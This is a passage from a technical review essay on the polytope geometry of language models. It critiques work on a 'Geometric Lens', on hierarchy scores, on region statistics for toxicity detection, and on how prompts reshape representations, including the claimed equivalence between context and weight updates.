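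It is also doubtful that the power diagram caused the improvements. A linear classifier takes a list of numbers as input, so the test represents a cell by its centre c and one extra number, ‖c‖² − ν, where ν is the cell's weight. Since c = w/2 and ν = b + ‖w‖²/4, the extra number is −b. Most current models have no biases in their decision layer, as Ma and Wolfinger note, and for these models the extra number is zero. The classifier then receives only the output weights, divided by two, so any advantage over whitened weights must come from not whitening them.

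### Can one cell contain another?

Ma and Wolfinger also look for hierarchy, such as the relation between "animal" and "dog", in the geometry of the cells. They define the degree to which concept j dominates concept k as

ν_j − ν_k − ‖c_j − c_k‖²

and state that if this is positive, the cell of j contains the cell of k. This can't be right in general. Cells of a partition don't overlap, so one cell can contain another only if the second is empty.

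The score is the difference between the two tokens' scores at a single point, the centre of k. If it is positive, this centre lies on j's side of the boundary between them. But the difference between two tokens' scores is an affine function of the state, so unless the two centres coincide, it is positive on one side of a flat surface and negative on the other. The proof is therefore wrong to conclude from a comparison at one point that j scores higher than k everywhere.

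The earlier giraffe and okapi example is a counterexample. The giraffe cell is centred at (1, 0) and has weight 1. With a bias of −3, the okapi cell is centred at (0, 1) and has weight −2. Giraffe then dominates okapi with a score of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. But at (0, 2) the okapi output is 1 and the giraffe output is 0, so the okapi cell is neither empty nor part of the giraffe cell.

The score might still be related to hierarchy in practice. To test this, Ma and Wolfinger counted a relation as found if the category's score over a word was higher than its average score over random tokens. They found 95 to 98% of the relations in the four categories in Gemma-3-270M, and 59 to 88% in Phi-2. In Gemma-2-2B, however, they found only 56.7% of the animal relations, slightly below the 57.9% for a random control. In Pythia-70M, they found 45.2% of the cognition relations, below both the control and the rival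 method. The comparison with the rival method is weak because its list of attributes wasn't available, so Ma and Wolfinger had to approximate it.

In an example with the word "Dogs", the score separated broader terms such as "Pets" and "Animals" from "puppy", "furry" and "barking", while distance alone did not. But "furry" and "barking" aren't kinds of dog, so the score may reflect a looser association between words.

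### Recovering a fact despite a misleading prompt

Ma and Wolfinger also tested the four models with prompts that distract a model from a fact it can otherwise recall. In one prompt, Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world, and the model must complete a sentence about the city where the Louvre is. The correct answer is still Paris, but the models usually answered Marseille or Lyon. Across about 100 such prompts each for Paris, London and Berlin, the models answered correctly in 0 to 19% of cases, depending on the model and city.

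They then read the state at layer 20 instead of using the final answer. With the Geometric Lens, Phi-2's accuracy was 56% for Paris, 31% for London and 49% for Berlin. Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a separate run with its own prompt, gave 55%, 25% and 13%, in the same order. The logit lens, which applies the decision layer directly to the state, gave 5%, 15% and 0%. Across all four models, the Geometric Lens was best in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied with Patchscopes in the other. The Geometric Lens's accuracy ranged from 6% to 61%.

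These results suggest that the correct city is often present in the middle of the network before later layers replace it. They are less clear evidence that the lens reads states more accurately than competing methods, because after layer 20 the lens removes the distraction by preventing the token from attending to the names Marseille and Lyon. This helps when the context is irrelevant, but if the prompt had said that Paris and Lyon had swapped names, ignoring that context might have produced the wrong answer. The experiment didn't include such prompts. The choice of layer 20 was also based on one simple prompt, and layer 20 is at a different relative depth in different models.

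### Region statistics and toxic text

Earlier, Balestriero and colleagues used regions to detect toxic text, without assigning a meaning to any region. They computed seven numbers for each layer of a language model. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, over the text, of the share of feed-forward units that are on for each token. The other three are the minimum, average and standard deviation of the distance from a token's state to the nearest boundary. For the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, this gives 224 numbers per text.

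A linear classifier using these numbers reached an AUC of 99.18%. AUC is the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Six existing detectors reached 65 to 82% on the same texts. A version of the method that used only the first three layers and a different type of classifier was as fast as the fastest of these detectors and still reached about 95% (the paper gives both 94.68% and 95.68%).

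The dataset may have made the task easier, because many of the toxic examples were ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place. A detector could have responded to the interruption instead of the toxicity. Inserting harmless sentences in the same way would have tested this. The insertions can't fully explain the results, though, because the method also reached 99.88% on a collection of Wikipedia comments without them, compared with 98.85% for the best entry in a public competition.

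*On polytopes* interprets the result as a measurement of curvature. Vaintrob suggests that training a model on human feedback to avoid toxic output resembles memorisation, and that it leaves the function more sharply curved around the inputs that the training affected. This does not easily explain why the classifier still reached 98.45% with Mistral-7B, which Balestriero and colleagues included because it had not had such training.

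However, Vaintrob's more general point still holds. The seven numbers are averages and extremes, like a temperature or a pressure, and don't identify a region for toxicity. They measure how many units are on but not which ones, so two texts in completely different regions can have the same numbers. The main comparison also didn't include a linear classifier trained directly on Llama's activations, so it's unclear whether the region statistics provide any information that directions don't.

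### A concept that exists only in the prompt

A prompt can explain what an okapi is or give a familiar word a new meaning. The model can then use the concept without changing its weights or the boundaries they set in its feed-forward blocks. Because the weights stay the same, they lose no old knowledge, and the next conversation starts without the new concept. Old knowledge can still become harder to retrieve during the conversation, as it did when the models answered Lyon instead of Paris.

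Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied how a model's states for words change when the words are given new roles. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, generated a long list by walking randomly from neighbour to neighbour, and had Llama-3.1-8B continue the walk. As the list grew, the average states of the words in a late layer took on the grid's layout. When the words formed a ring instead, the states for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching the words' positions on the ring.

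They then put the days of the week on a ring in the wrong order. With enough text, the model followed the new order, even though the usual circle from Monday to Sunday remained in the two directions in which the states varied most. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions, much as a new class can use the spare dimensions of a frozen network.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model first reorganises its states and then uses them to choose the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler mechanism. An induction circuit is a group of attention heads that follows the rule "if B came after A earlier, predict B after the next A". In a random walk, this rule always gives a valid neighbour. Disabling the heads in these circuits made the model substantially worse at the task.

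The grid pattern could also arise without the model computing a grid, simply because neighbouring words appear next to each other in the text. Suppose the words' original states are perpendicular and have length 1, and attention adds to each state half of the state of the word before it. On a ring of at least six words, each word's average state contains a quarter of each neighbour's original state. The dot product of two average states is 0.5 for neighbours, about 0.06 for words two steps apart, and 0 for words three steps apart, so neighbours end up close together.

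In *Belief or Circuitry* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues found evidence for both mechanisms. When they mixed walks on two graphs, the model represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Moving late-layer activations from one run to another carried over the preference for a graph almost completely.

A model can't always use a new structure that appears in its states. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same kind of random walk. The models continued the walk well immediately after it, but badly after a few formatting tokens, although their states reflected the grid equally well in both cases. In another task, examples showed a rule such as "move two steps down the grid". The models reached about 40% accuracy at best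 on a 4 × 4 grid, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better when the words lay on a line, but not on grids. Newer models may have overcome this.

A conversation can also change how a model represents things it already knew. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a model claims to be conscious. For questions about that topic, the true and false answers switched sides, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. A story presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. So neither a fixed direction nor a fixed region on one side of a boundary reliably shows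 what the model treats as true.

### Does region transport explain this?

All these changes fit the description of attention moving states among fixed regions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that one can equally well describe them as changes to the boundaries. Let a be the attention block's output for a token without the context, a + δ its output with the context, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward block. Processing a + δ gives the same result as processing a after adding to W the matrix

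ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW times a is Wδ. No smaller change to W gives the same weighted sums.

In the toy network, suppose the context moves a state from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.6), across the slanting line from polytope 110 to 111. The equivalent weight change, ΔW, leaves the state at (0.2, 0.3) and changes the incoming weights of h₃ from (1, 1) to about (2.08, 2.62). In both cases, the sum for h₃ is 0.2, so the unit is on. The weight change moves the boundary across the state, as in forgetting. But ΔW is different for each token and disappears with the context, whereas a training step changes the weights for every later input.

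*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, later layers and layer normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to the blocks used in Gemma models.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the model never computes ΔW and that the equivalence holds for any prompt, even with untrained weights. The equivalence therefore can't explain why a model learns from one prompt and not from another. Region transport has the same weakness. Δ is defined as whatever the other tokens add, so every effect of the context counts as transport, including the inert grids and the reversed answers about consciousness. The account doesn't predict that a story presented as fiction should move the states less. It only redescribes the effects of context,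 though it does so exactly, apart from the approximations needed to define the regions.

To explain learning from a prompt, one would have to predict from the text how the model's internal states shift. Induction circuits make this possible for random walks, and disabling them shows that the model depends on them. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that context moves different concepts by different amounts, partly depending on how concrete they are. The pattern of shifts in one model predicted shifts in others better than chance. Such regularities could eventually make transport predictive, but they describe the shifts, and one can find them without using polytope boundaries. They may also differ between tasks. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that the path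 of the states gets consistently straighter over natural text and grid walks, but not when the prompt consists of a few worked examples.

Ma and Wolfinger tested the Geometric Lens only on facts that the models had learned in training, but it could still be useful on Park and colleagues' grid. Applied to a word there, it would show whether the word's state at a given layer already leads to a valid neighbour or whether the model still has to look up the neighbour in the text.

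Dherin and colleagues also tried to replace the token-specific changes with a single permanent one. In a one-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, they fitted one matrix to up to 100 queries. With enough queries, the altered network gave nearly the same answers to new queries without the context as the original network gave with it. A developer could use such a matrix to make a concept from a prompt permanent. But the matrix would apply to every input, including unrelated ones, so the network could again forget old concepts.
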